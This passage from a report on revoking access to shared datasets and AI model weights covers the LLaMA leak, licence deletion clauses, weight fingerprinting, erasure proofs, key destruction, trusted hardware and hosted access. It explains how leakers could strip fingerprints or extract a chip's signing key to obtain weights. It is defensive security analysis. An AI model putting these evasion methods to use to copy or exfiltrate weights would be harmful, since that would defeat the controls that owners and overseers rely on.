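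On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The files spread through BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone also used Meta's GitHub page to propose that Meta add the link. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought Meta had ended up in the worst position because most of the public still lacked access, but anyone with bad intentions could get it.

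Meta then turned to copyright law, and a firm acting for the company asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a repository that helped people download the weights (*Notice of Claimed Infringement*, 20 March 2023). The firm had looked at some of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) and believed that most of them infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, twice as many as UK Biobank's 110 notices covered. The notice had no effect on sharing over BitTorrent or on anyone who already had the files.

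Meta's legal ground was also uncertain. A draft reply posted on GitHub argued that copyright does not protect weights, because they capture facts from public text and are functional rather than creative. Probably nobody sent the draft, since the sender's name is blank. It wrongly treats most text on the public web as free of copyright, but its point about function is stronger, because an automated process sets the weights and copyright normally requires a human author. UK Biobank faces a similar doubt over its tables of diagnoses.

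On 6 June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, what safeguards it had used and how it had tracked the copies since (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread, and asked whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own systems instead. The misuse they cited was fairly mild, such as automating conversations on the dating app Tinder. They were more worried about later fraud and other crime, because a model like this "will always be available to bad actors" once it is public. Meta does not appear to have published the number of researchers it approved, which would be the most useful figure for anyone planning a similar release.

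Meta never regained control of LLaMA, and it soon stopped limiting its models to researchers. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use as well as research. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model designed to run on users' own computers. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants copyright permission irrevocably.

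### How long it takes to copy a model

The largest LLaMA model has 65 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 130 GB, which a connection of 1 gigabit per second can transfer in about 17 minutes. If a user rounds each weight to four bits, the model loses some accuracy but shrinks to 32.5 GB, which transfers in a little over 4 minutes and fits on a cheap USB stick.

Seventeen days passed between the 4chan post and Meta's notice to GitHub. One such connection, running continuously, could have sent about 1,400 full copies in that time. BitTorrent can be far faster because recipients also send copies to others. If everyone who has a copy passes it to one new person every 17 minutes, one copy becomes 1,024 after ten rounds, or just under three hours. Most home connections are slower, but even at a tenth of the speed, reaching 1,024 copies would take little more than a day. A takedown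 could contain a leak only if the developer noticed it almost immediately.

### What model licences require when permission ends

Meta's 2023 *LLaMA License Agreement*, in a copy hosted by the software company Wind River, did not require researchers to delete the model files when their permission ended. Meta could end that permission at any time by giving notice, and any breach ended it automatically. A researcher who received a notice could no longer lawfully use or copy the model, but could argue that leaving it on a disk broke no term.

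Meta also gave researchers permission to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" of the software for their noncommercial research, as long as copies carried the licence text. The licence was personal and banned sublicensing, so Meta presumably did not intend researchers to share the weights. Still, a researcher who sent the files to a colleague at another university might have believed this was allowed. That mistake is much less likely with dbGaP, because each outside collaborator needs separate approval.

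Meta has since added a duty to delete. Under the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, Meta may terminate the agreement if the user breaches a term, and the user must then delete the "Llama Materials" and stop using them. The Llama 3.2 license has the same clause. However, Meta gave up the power to terminate at will, so it could not use this clause to recall the weights from a laboratory that had complied with the license, even if it discovered a dangerous ability in the model.

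AlphaGenome is a model that predicts how DNA sequences regulate genes. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) allow Google to end anyone's permission to use the model at any time, after which the user must immediately delete all copies in their "possession or control". This duty covers the weights, the model's predictions, and derivatives of either, including other models trained to imitate AlphaGenome.

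The table compares these terms with two of the data agreements.

| | When the owner can end permission | What the recipient must delete | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 2023 | At any time, or automatically on breach | No stated duty | None |
| Llama 4 | After a breach | The "Llama Materials" | None |
| AlphaGenome | At any time | Weights, predictions and derivatives | None |
| dbGaP | At any time, and access lapses after a year without renewal | All copies and derivatives, with a narrow exception | A ticked box and an official's confirmation |
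| CMS | At expiry, after up to a year, or on suspected misuse | Originals, backups and identifiable derivatives | A certificate naming every file |

Google's list of what to delete is the broadest in the table. Taken literally, it would require the geneticist to delete the predictions behind a published paper, whereas dbGaP's exception might let her keep them. But the model licences have no equivalent of close-out, and the recipient does not have to send a certificate, list devices or allow an inspection. None of the three sets an end date, so the owner has no routine occasion to ask where the copies are. The duty to delete arises only after the owner has identified a user and sent a termination notice.

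Google's terms also let users pass the weights on, even publicly, if they include the terms and meet conditions such as noncommercial use. If Google ended the geneticist's permission, a colleague who had received the weights from her could keep using them until Google ended the colleague's permission too, and Google may not know about the colleague.

One of Google's clauses would be worth copying in data agreements. Because a breach of research terms may take years to be discovered, the clause lets either side bring a claim for two years after it learned of the breach, or should have, even if the normal legal deadline has passed. A custodian that finds an old copy on a former recipient's server might otherwise be too late to act.

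### What a gated repository controls

Many developers distribute weights through Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. A developer can gate a repository so that visitors can see the list of files but must log in, share their contact details and accept conditions before downloading them. On its Llama 2 page, Meta requests contact details alongside a licence that includes the duty to delete.

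A developer can review each request for model files or let the site approve every request automatically. OpenFold chose automatic approval for OpenFold3, a biology model, so anyone who answers a few simple questions gets the files. This process registers users more than it vets them, and the Apache 2.0 licence lets them share the files with people who never registered.

According to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, the owner of a gated repository can reject a previously accepted user at any time, and that user can no longer open the repository. The owner can also download an access report, which should help it identify whom to ask to delete copies. But a downloaded model runs from the user's own disk without contacting Hugging Face or the developer. Like a dbGaP suspension, rejection therefore blocks further downloads but doesn't stop the user from using a copy they already have.

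In June 2022, Hugging Face permanently disabled access to GPT-4chan, a model that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from an offensive section of 4chan. In *ykilcher/gpt-4chan*, the company explained that it had seen some research value in the model, such as learning what a model trained on such text would do, and had switched off the tool for trying it on the website. According to the online magazine The Gradient, staff hurriedly built a gate to restrict access as criticism grew, then disabled access soon afterwards. By then users had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. Disabling access probably put off some casual users, who now had to find one of those copies, but it didn't affect the copies people had already downloaded.

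Microsoft withdrew a more capable model, VibeVoice, in September 2025, although it had offered that one to everybody. It did so less than two weeks after release, too late to prevent copies from spreading. VibeVoice could generate up to 90 minutes of speech in as many as four voices. According to Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the company released it on 25 August, found people using it in ways it had not intended, and removed the code. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), the page for an unofficial package, reports that Microsoft deleted the largest version of the model on 4 September, and that backups of the code and weights were already online. Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, which offers one such copy, dates the deletion a day later and argues that Microsoft's original open-source licence still applies. That seems right, since the MIT licence has no clause for recalling software from people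 who comply with it.

Announcing a withdrawal in advance can prompt people to copy the models before they are removed. In May 2025 Civitai, another site for sharing models, announced that it would ban models that imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short period before removal. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users organised on the chat service Discord to save the models and upload them to Hugging Face. A developer that wants to withdraw a model should end access to downloads first and explain afterwards. It still has to notify people who already have copies, because it needs them to delete the files.

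### How far the comparison with data holds

Datasets and model weights are both files that a recipient can use offline without the owner's knowledge. Stray copies of both end up in backups and snapshots, and with departing students. Download tools often store models in a hidden folder, so a researcher could delete the copy in the project folder and miss another on the same machine.

Weights are easier to contain than patient data in some respects. UK Biobank's data got onto GitHub partly because researchers accidentally uploaded a few rows of patient records. A few rows of weights are useless, and no one would email a 130 GB file by accident. Large models also need expensive hardware to run, so an institution may have only a few machines worth searching, though compression lets these models run on more machines every year.

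Models that a recipient has made from the weights are much harder to recognise. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can change every number in the file. Merging averages the weights with those of a related model. Compression rounds them, so a search for identical files finds nothing. A recipient can also train a new model on the original's answers to many questions, a process called distillation. The new model can reproduce much of the original's ability without containing any of its weights. Unlike the geneticist's filtered table, which still has a row for each patient, a distilled model has no such trace of its source. Google's terms sensibly cover distilled models explicitly, but Google would struggle to identify one.

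Recipients also have a stronger reason to keep a model than to keep data. Once the geneticist has published her kidney paper, the raw genomes may be a burden to her, but her laboratory may rely on a useful model every day, and deleting it would stop that work. But newer models replace old ones within months, so she may lose interest in this one sooner, and a developer that can offer the next version has some leverage over her.

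Model weights differ most from controlled-access data in the effect of a single leak. Once one laboratory's copy of a model appears on BitTorrent, anyone can download the whole model, so deleting the other copies achieves very little. If one university loses a UK Biobank extract, deletion by the other universities still protects the volunteers, because the lost extract may cover only some of the records and may reach only a few people.

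Suppose each recipient independently has a 1% chance per year of leaking the weights publicly while it holds them. In the first column below, recipients keep their copies for five years. In the second, 90% delete them after one year and the rest keep them.

| Recipients | Chance of a public leak within five years: all keep copies | 90% delete after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39% | 13% |
| 100 | 99% | 76% |

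With 10 recipients, deletion cuts the risk of a leak by two thirds, even though one recipient still has a copy. With 100 recipients, a leak is likely with or without deletion, and there is a 63% chance of one in the first year, before any deletion is due. The 1% leak rate is an assumption, and Meta's experience suggests it may be far too low for a popular model, but the pattern would be similar at other rates. A deletion clause is most useful when the developer has approved very few people and nobody has leaked the weights yet.

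### What fingerprints can trace

A developer can give each recipient a slightly different copy to trace leaks, much as UK Biobank does with project-specific ID numbers. Google DeepMind does something similar with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. According to its access form, *AlphaFold 3*, each file of weights will contain an identifier unique to the applicant's request. Google may also keep records of applicants' downloads for an extended period to investigate violations.

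The form does not describe how the identifier works, so it is unclear how easily someone could remove it. A label in the file's header would disappear if a user converted the model to another format, but a pattern in the weights would be much harder to lose by accident.

For example, a developer could choose a million weights and nudge each one slightly up or down, following a secret random sequence that differs for each recipient. If it later obtains a leaked copy, it can subtract the original weights and check whether the differences follow any recipient's sequence. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, which adds noise to the comparison. If those changes are typically 100 times the size of a nudge and unrelated to the sequence, the match with the right recipient is still √1,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10 standard deviations above chance, which is too strong to be a coincidence.

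This works well against a leaker who isn't trying to hide. If two recipients average their copies before fine-tuning, each one's nudges shrink by half and the match falls to 5 standard deviations. With ten recipients, it falls to 1 standard deviation, too weak to accuse anybody. A leaker could also reorder the units inside the network, which leaves the model's answers unchanged but moves the weights to different positions. The developer can often undo the reordering by comparing the leaked copy with the original. The pattern doesn't help against distillation, because the new model has entirely new weights.

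The developer also needs the leaked file to run this test, and someone who offers the model through a website need not release it. For another kind of fingerprint, the developer trains each copy to give a particular reply to a secret prompt, and can then try that prompt on the website. The reply often survives ordinary fine-tuning, but the operator can block strange prompts or train the model further to erase it. In general, current fingerprints survive routine changes much better than deliberate removal by someone who knows about them.

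Even a perfect fingerprint can only link a copy to the request it came from. AlphaFold 3 users may share the weights within their organisation, so the applicant may not be the person who leaked them. Like UK Biobank's ID numbers, a fingerprint also reveals nothing about a copy that stays private.

### Lending the weights of biological models

Vetted access to weights matters most in biology, because a model that helps design a treatment might also help design something harmful. Current arrangements differ a lot in who gets access, and most barely address when it ends.

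Applicants for AlphaFold 3's weights give an organisational email address and a public website that confirms the organisation exists. Google decides at its own discretion, usually within two or three working days. Successful applicants may not share the weights outside their organisation. The summary of the terms on the application form includes no end date. AlphaGenome's terms let Google end access but set no date, and OpenFold3's licence is permanent.

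Of these arrangements, only NIH's pause on generative models trained on its controlled-access data ties possession of weights to an approval that expires. Researchers must give up the models at close-out. The pause is meant to protect privacy, but a developer could use the same structure for a model with dangerous capabilities.

Such a developer would also need to change the vetting. Google's conditions for AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome are mostly meant to keep companies from using the models commercially. AlphaGenome's terms forbid dangerous and illegal uses, but a university address is weak evidence of what somebody intends. An NIH committee at least reads a description of the proposed research before it approves a request.

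Google's terms also treat users as accepting on behalf of their organisation if they have explicit or implicit authority to do so. A doctoral student could click to accept them without the university's legal office knowing. Facebook had a similar problem with Kogan, whose university had not signed anything. For a high-risk model, a signature from an official who can commit the institution would be well worth the delay.

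### Whether to treat release as irreversible

Contract terms do change how institutions behave. The computing service at Monash University in Australia provides the AlphaFold 3 software and reference data but not the weights. Monash University's *AlphaFold 3* tells researchers to obtain their own, so that they understand the legal limits. Google did not have to inspect Monash for this to happen. But each researcher then copies a separate set of weights to the university's cluster. Having one managed copy per institution, as under Add Health's approach, would leave fewer copies to delete.

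The 2023 licence also required LLaMA users to cover Meta's losses and legal costs from claims arising out of their use of the model or a breach of the licence. Google's AlphaGenome terms have a similar but narrower clause. A university has good reason to take this obligation seriously because it has assets and a reputation to lose, but an anonymous 4chan user does not, and Meta would have had to identify that user before enforcing the clause.

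Meta could not get the LLaMA weights back after they left the approved group, even though it had a revocable licence, a copyright claim and a cooperative website. This is the case for treating any release as irreversible. A developer should therefore assume it will never recover the weights when deciding whether to send them out, and use the contract to make a leak less likely or to delay it. Relying on a contract in this way conflicts with treating release as irreversible only if someone offers the deletion clause as the reason a release is safe.

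Delaying a leak can be valuable. LLaMA was the most powerful language model available to the public when it leaked, but Meta released a stronger one itself in July, so the leak brought the public's access forward by less than five months. If a developer expects to publish a model within a year anyway, a contract that holds for most of that year may be good enough. This doesn't apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because it remains just as dangerous after a better model comes out. For such a model, keeping the weights on the developer's own servers or in sealed hardware would be better than relying on recipients to delete them.

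## Technical schemes for proving deletion or ending access

Contracts, audits and fingerprints all leave the owner depending on what recipients do with their copies. Computer scientists have tried to remove that dependence with mathematics and special hardware. Most of their schemes do roughly what they were designed to do, but they were usually designed for other problems, such as cleaning infected sensors or erasing old backups. Few help once a recipient has had the chance to save a readable copy of the file, and the more promising ones never give the recipient that chance.

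### Filling a device with random data

A proof of secure erasure lets one computer, the verifier, check that another has overwritten its memory. Perito and Tsudik introduced the idea in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010) for cheap sensors that might carry malware. In the simplest version, the verifier sends as many random bits as the device can store, and the device stores them and sends them back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit has no room for anything else.

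The device can return a short checksum instead of sending all the random data back. Perito and Tsudik chose a checksum that needs a key, and used the last bits of the random data as that key. The device can't start calculating until it has received all the data, so it has to store the data first. With an ordinary checksum, it could calculate as the bits arrived and never store them. On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and the checksum took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method.

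The proof holds only if the verifier knows exactly how much memory the device has and nobody has added more. The device also needs a small program in read-only memory that malware cannot alter, and it must get no help from any other machine during the test.

Suppose a custodian tried this on the geneticist's server, which has 1 TB of storage and a 1 gigabit per second connection. Sending 8 trillion random bits would take 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, plus the time to calculate the checksum. That would be tolerable once, at the end of a project. A pass would show that the server no longer holds the genomes, much as a sanitisation certificate does. But the server would also pass if the geneticist had copied the genomes to an external drive the day before, so the custodian would still have to find any other devices that hold them.

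The server could also pass the test without erasing the genomes by forwarding the random bits to a second machine, which would store them and calculate the checksum. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) note in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* that designers have long known about this weakness. Most earlier protocols assume that the device is isolated, which in practice means jamming its radio or putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks signals.

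Bursuc and colleagues use timing instead of isolation. Once the device has filled its memory, the verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks and times each answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer that arrives within a microsecond of the request must have come from less than 150 metres away. The verifier only needs to check a sample of blocks. If the server has kept 1 GB of its 1 TB for the genomes, each request has a one in 1,000 chance of hitting a missing block, and about 4,600 requests give a 99% chance of hitting at least one.

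The timing test addresses the problem of a distant accomplice, but a university's second server may be in the same rack, where the added delay may be too short to detect. The test also cannot detect a copy on a disconnected external drive.

Researchers have tried these protocols only on very small devices. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven of them on three microcontrollers, the largest of which had 440 KB of memory. All three devices could run them, though slow ones took several seconds, and no protocol was best in every setting. Some protocols reduce communication by sending a short seed from which the device generates the data. One of these can guarantee erasure of only 1/32 of the memory, which would leave 969 GB unaccounted for on the geneticist's server. Both papers also distinguish their aim from data destruction,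 because the protocols are not designed to stop a forensic laboratory from recovering the earlier data.

A proof of erasure might be useful if the custodian had supplied the only device that ever held the data and had kept it off every network, but a custodian with that much control could probably ask for the device back instead.

### Destroying the key instead of the file

The geneticist's IT department may be unable to remove her files from old backups. Boneh and Lipton solved this problem for magnetic tape in *A Revocable Backup System* (1996). Their system encrypts each file with its own random key before writing it to tape. Erasing the key deletes the file from every tape at once, without anyone having to fetch the tapes from storage.

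The keys need backing up too, or a disk crash would make every tape useless. But if the system wrote the list of keys to tape unencrypted, anyone could recover an erased key from an old tape. Boneh and Lipton's system therefore encrypts the list with a new master key at each backup and never writes the master key to tape. An operator can write the new master key on paper and destroy the previous one. With daily backups, a file becomes unrecoverable within 24 hours of the owner's request.

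Users can also set keys to expire. If the system makes a new key for a document every month and keeps only the previous 12, backups older than about a year automatically become unreadable.

This scheme works only if nobody but the operating system ever knew the key. That is realistic for a backup, because no one needs to read the tape in ordinary work. A university that encrypted its backups this way from the start could truthfully tell a custodian that they were unreadable once the keys were destroyed. It would need to protect the keys as carefully as the files themselves. NIST (2025) added advice to its sanitisation guidance on destroying keys and on when an organisation may rely on keys that someone else manages.

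Perlman pointed out in *File System Design with Assured Delete* that it is difficult to keep keys safe for a set period and then reliably destroy every copy. Perlman's solution was to give this job to an outside service, the "ephemerizer", which needs to be trusted only a little. A research custodian could run such a service itself and would then not have to rely on the university to destroy the key.

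*Vanish* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2009) was designed to work without a trusted service. It encrypted a message, split the key into shares and scattered them across Vuze, a file-sharing network of more than a million computers. By default there were ten shares, and any seven could rebuild the key. Computers on the network discarded stored values after about eight hours, so the key disappeared on its own and every copy of the message became unreadable.

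The team expected an attacker to try recording the shares before they expired and estimated that this would cost around $860,000 a year. Soon afterwards, *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs*, by Wolchok, Hofmann and colleagues, showed how to do it for $5,900. Their programs joined the network under many false identities, and neighbouring computers automatically sent them copies of stored values. A program needed only three minutes under each identity to collect nearly all the values stored nearby, so it could use 160 identities before a message expired. The attack recovered the keys to more than 99% of messages.

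An attacker's success rises steeply once the proportion of shares recorded passes a certain point, not steadily as the Vanish team had assumed. If seven of ten shares are enough to read a message, an attacker who records 90% of all shares can read almost 99% of messages.

University of Washington researchers released another prototype that split keys across two networks, which should make this kind of harvesting harder. But more than this attack, a custodian has to worry about a recipient who chooses to keep the readable text, and Geambasu and colleagues stated plainly that Vanish could not protect against that. They wanted to protect two people who trusted each other from someone who obtained their messages later, perhaps with a subpoena.

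Suppose NIH had encrypted the kidney genomes and destroyed its only copy of the key when the geneticist's approval ended. Encrypted copies in the university's backups or on a lost USB stick would become unreadable to anyone without the key. A colleague who had saved the key could still open the file, and a typical 256-bit key is easy to save because it can be written in 64 characters. The student who had decrypted a subset to analyse it would not need the key. Destroying the key therefore ends access only for people who kept neither the key nor a decrypted file, and researchers have to decrypt data to use them.

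### Files that open only inside approved hardware

An owner can try to close this gap by letting the recipient use a file without ever holding it in readable form. This requires trusted hardware, meaning a processor that keeps part of its memory encrypted and closed to everyone else, including the machine's administrator. For model weights, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and sends them. The recipient can store and back up the encrypted file anywhere.
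2. The recipient starts an approved program inside the protected memory.
3. The processor calculates a short digest of that program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This is called remote attestation.
4. The owner's server checks the signature, compares the digest with a list of approved programs and confirms that the recipient's approval is still valid. It then sends the decryption key in a form that only this session can read.
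5. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory and answers the recipient's prompts. When the session ends, the key and the readable weights disappear.

After the approval expires, the server stops sending the decryption key, so every copy of the data is unreadable, including any forgotten in a backup. The owner doesn't have to find the copies or ask anyone to delete them.

The owner would also need to limit how long each session lasts, since refusing new keys does not stop a program that already has one. If the program must renew its permission every 24 hours, a recipient could keep using the model for up to a day after approval ends. A shorter period would let the owner end access sooner, but a fault in the owner's server would also interrupt research sooner.

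Attestation proves which program received the key, but not that the program is safe. If the approved program lets researchers run any code and save the results, someone can save the weights. The owner therefore has to approve a narrow program or inspect its output. This is easier for a model that only answers prompts than for the geneticist's data, because she writes new code every week and her results are tables that might contain patients' records. If she had downloaded the genomes as ordinary files the year before, moving her to sealed files would not affect that earlier copy.

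In a 2024 benchmark on Nvidia's H100 chips, Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7% and barely slowed large models. Most of the delay came from moving encrypted data between the main processor and the graphics chip, so work that moves more data, such as training on many machines, may slow down more. The owner also has to maintain the key server, review each version of the program and support the researchers who use it, which could easily be a bigger burden than the lost speed.

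The technology is already in commercial use. Microsoft rents out machines with protected graphics chips on its Azure cloud. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute, where an iPhone sends a request to a server only after verifying that the server is running software Apple has published for inspection.

But these services mainly protect a customer's data from the company that runs the machine. When an owner lends out weights, the person it needs to guard against may have physical access to the machine, and manufacturers generally do not promise protection against someone who can open the case. Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted hardware by observing side effects such as timing or by tampering with the equipment, and in 2025 several teams showed that physical attacks could be cheap. An attacker who extracts a chip's signing key could make an ordinary computer pass attestation,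 and the owner's server would then send that computer the decryption key.

One such success would produce a readable copy of the weights that would stay usable after any expiry date. The risk would be much lower if someone other than the recipient ran the data centre where the machines were kept, though that loses some of the convenience of lending. For most universities, sealed hardware would still be much better than a plain download, since it protects completely against forgotten copies and makes deliberate copying much harder.

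### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics allows a proof of deletion that is impossible with ordinary files. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare it to returning a locked safe. If someone returns the safe unopened and never had the key, the owner knows that they can't read the contents later. But someone who returns an ordinary encrypted file can keep an identical copy. Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state, so a file in quantum form behaves more like the safe.

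The sender encodes random bits in single particles, such as photons, preparing each particle in one of two ways. The recipient does not know which way was used. Bits prepared the first way hide the message, and the rest are used to check deletion. Each type can be read reliably only with its own kind of measurement. The wrong kind gives a random answer and destroys the original value.

To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle with the second kind of measurement and sends the results to the sender, who compares them with the check bits. A recipient who had secretly measured everything the first way, to read the message once the key came out, would have to guess each check bit. With 20 check bits, the chance of guessing them all is about one in a million. Broadbent and Islam proved that no other cheating strategy does meaningfully better. A practical scheme needs more check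 bits because it has to tolerate some errors. If the results pass, the recipient can no longer recover the message, even if the key later becomes public.

The proof requires that the recipient not have the key until after deletion, which rules out most research use. Broadbent and Islam note that someone with both the key and the encrypted message could read the message without disturbing it and still produce a valid certificate. Once the geneticist has opened the genomes to analyse them, they are ordinary data on an ordinary computer, and she can copy them as often as she likes. Certified deletion could therefore show that she never opened a file, but it couldn't show that she had deleted every copy of a file she had used.

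It is therefore better suited to storage companies than to researchers. The latest theoretical work, *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (Kalai and Raizes, 2026), describes a scheme for a customer who has only an ordinary computer and stores data on somebody else's quantum server. The customer can upload the data over an ordinary connection, check later that nobody has stolen them, and retrieve them while proving that the server has lost them. Anyone can verify the deletion certificate. Using an ordinary connection makes the guarantee somewhat weaker, because the scheme relies on a mathematical problem that researchers believe even quantum computers cannot solve efficiently. An attacker with unlimited computing power could work out the data from a record of the upload.

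Experiments are much less advanced. The first, reported in *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (Hufnagel, Broadbent and Karimi, 2023), used photons with two, four or eight possible states.

| Possible states per photon | Error rate measured | Highest error rate the scheme tolerates | Message bits per message photon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96% | 11.00% | 0.84 |
| 4 | 2.4% | 18.93% | 1.60 |
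| 8 | 7.2% | 24.70% | 1.85 |

The errors were comfortably below the limits, so the basic method works. About 1,000 photons a second got through the equipment. At that rate and 0.84 bits per photon, sending the 130 GB of the largest LLaMA model would take about 39 years, even if every photon carried part of the message. An owner could avoid this delay by sending the weights as an ordinary encrypted file and sending only the 256-bit key in quantum form, which would take seconds.

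Storage is a harder problem. Hufnagel and colleagues had no practical quantum memory, so the receiver had to measure each photon as it arrived and could not decide months later whether to read or delete it. A year-long approval would need a memory that preserves the photons' states for a year. Even with such a memory, the certificate would be useless once the researcher had opened the file.

### Hosted access

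The simplest way to end access to a model is to keep it on the owner's machines from the start and have researchers send prompts over the internet and receive the answers. The owner can then revoke access by closing the account, which takes effect at once and doesn't depend on the recipient's honesty, memory or backup system. UK Biobank moved researchers to an analysis platform for similar reasons.

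Closing an account does not recover the answers a researcher has saved, and someone with enough of them could train an imitation of the model through distillation. A researcher may also have shared a password, as happened at two of the hospitals in the Xianyu case. Unlike with a downloaded copy, the owner can at least see how each account uses the model and set limits.

Researchers can do a lot of safety research with only prompts. They can measure what a model knows, test whether it refuses dangerous requests, look for bias, try to get around its safeguards or study how people use it. But they cannot look inside the model to see how it produces an answer, and they could not have run the unlearning experiments described earlier, which required compressing or retraining the models. Those experiments revealed a serious weakness that prompts had not, so an owner that offers only prompts may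 be excluding the people most likely to find its mistakes.

Owners can give users more than prompt access without giving up the weights. Several companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and the resulting version stays on the company's servers. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American academic project, lets researchers read and change the internal activity of large models it hosts. Its models are already public, so theft is not a concern, but the project shows that this kind of work can be done remotely.

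| Research | Prompts only | Deeper access on the owner's machines | Own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing answers and safeguards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Studying internal activity | No | Yes, within the owner's limits | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | If the owner provides it | Yes |
| Compressing or editing the weights | No | If the owner provides it | Yes |
| Rerunning the work after approval ends | No | No | Possible, but a breach if the terms require deletion |

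An owner that reveals a model's internal activity also has to consider whether researchers could use it to reconstruct the weights. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies 8,192 input numbers by a table of weights. A researcher who records the exact inputs and outputs for 8,192 sufficiently varied examples can solve for every weight in the table. However, those records take at least as much space as the table, so a limit on outgoing data protects the model as a whole. With a limit of 1 GB a month per account, exporting a 130 GB model through one account would take nearly 11 years, or almost three years if the model were compressed to four bits per weight. A plain download would take minutes. The limit provides much less protection against distillation.

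Hosting gives the owner power over the research as well as the model. The owner can read researchers' prompts, and its terms may forbid probing that would embarrass it. Independent researchers will reasonably want a written promise that the owner won't close their accounts because it dislikes their findings.

The owner can also end access for people who have done nothing wrong. In March 2023 OpenAI gave users three days' notice that it would switch off Codex, a code-writing model that many published studies had relied on. It kept the model available to researchers after they objected. Once a company retires a version of a hosted model, nobody outside the company can repeat experiments that used it. An owner that refuses to release copies for safety reasons should therefore keep old versions running for a stated period, or at least store them and restart them when someone needs to check a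 result.
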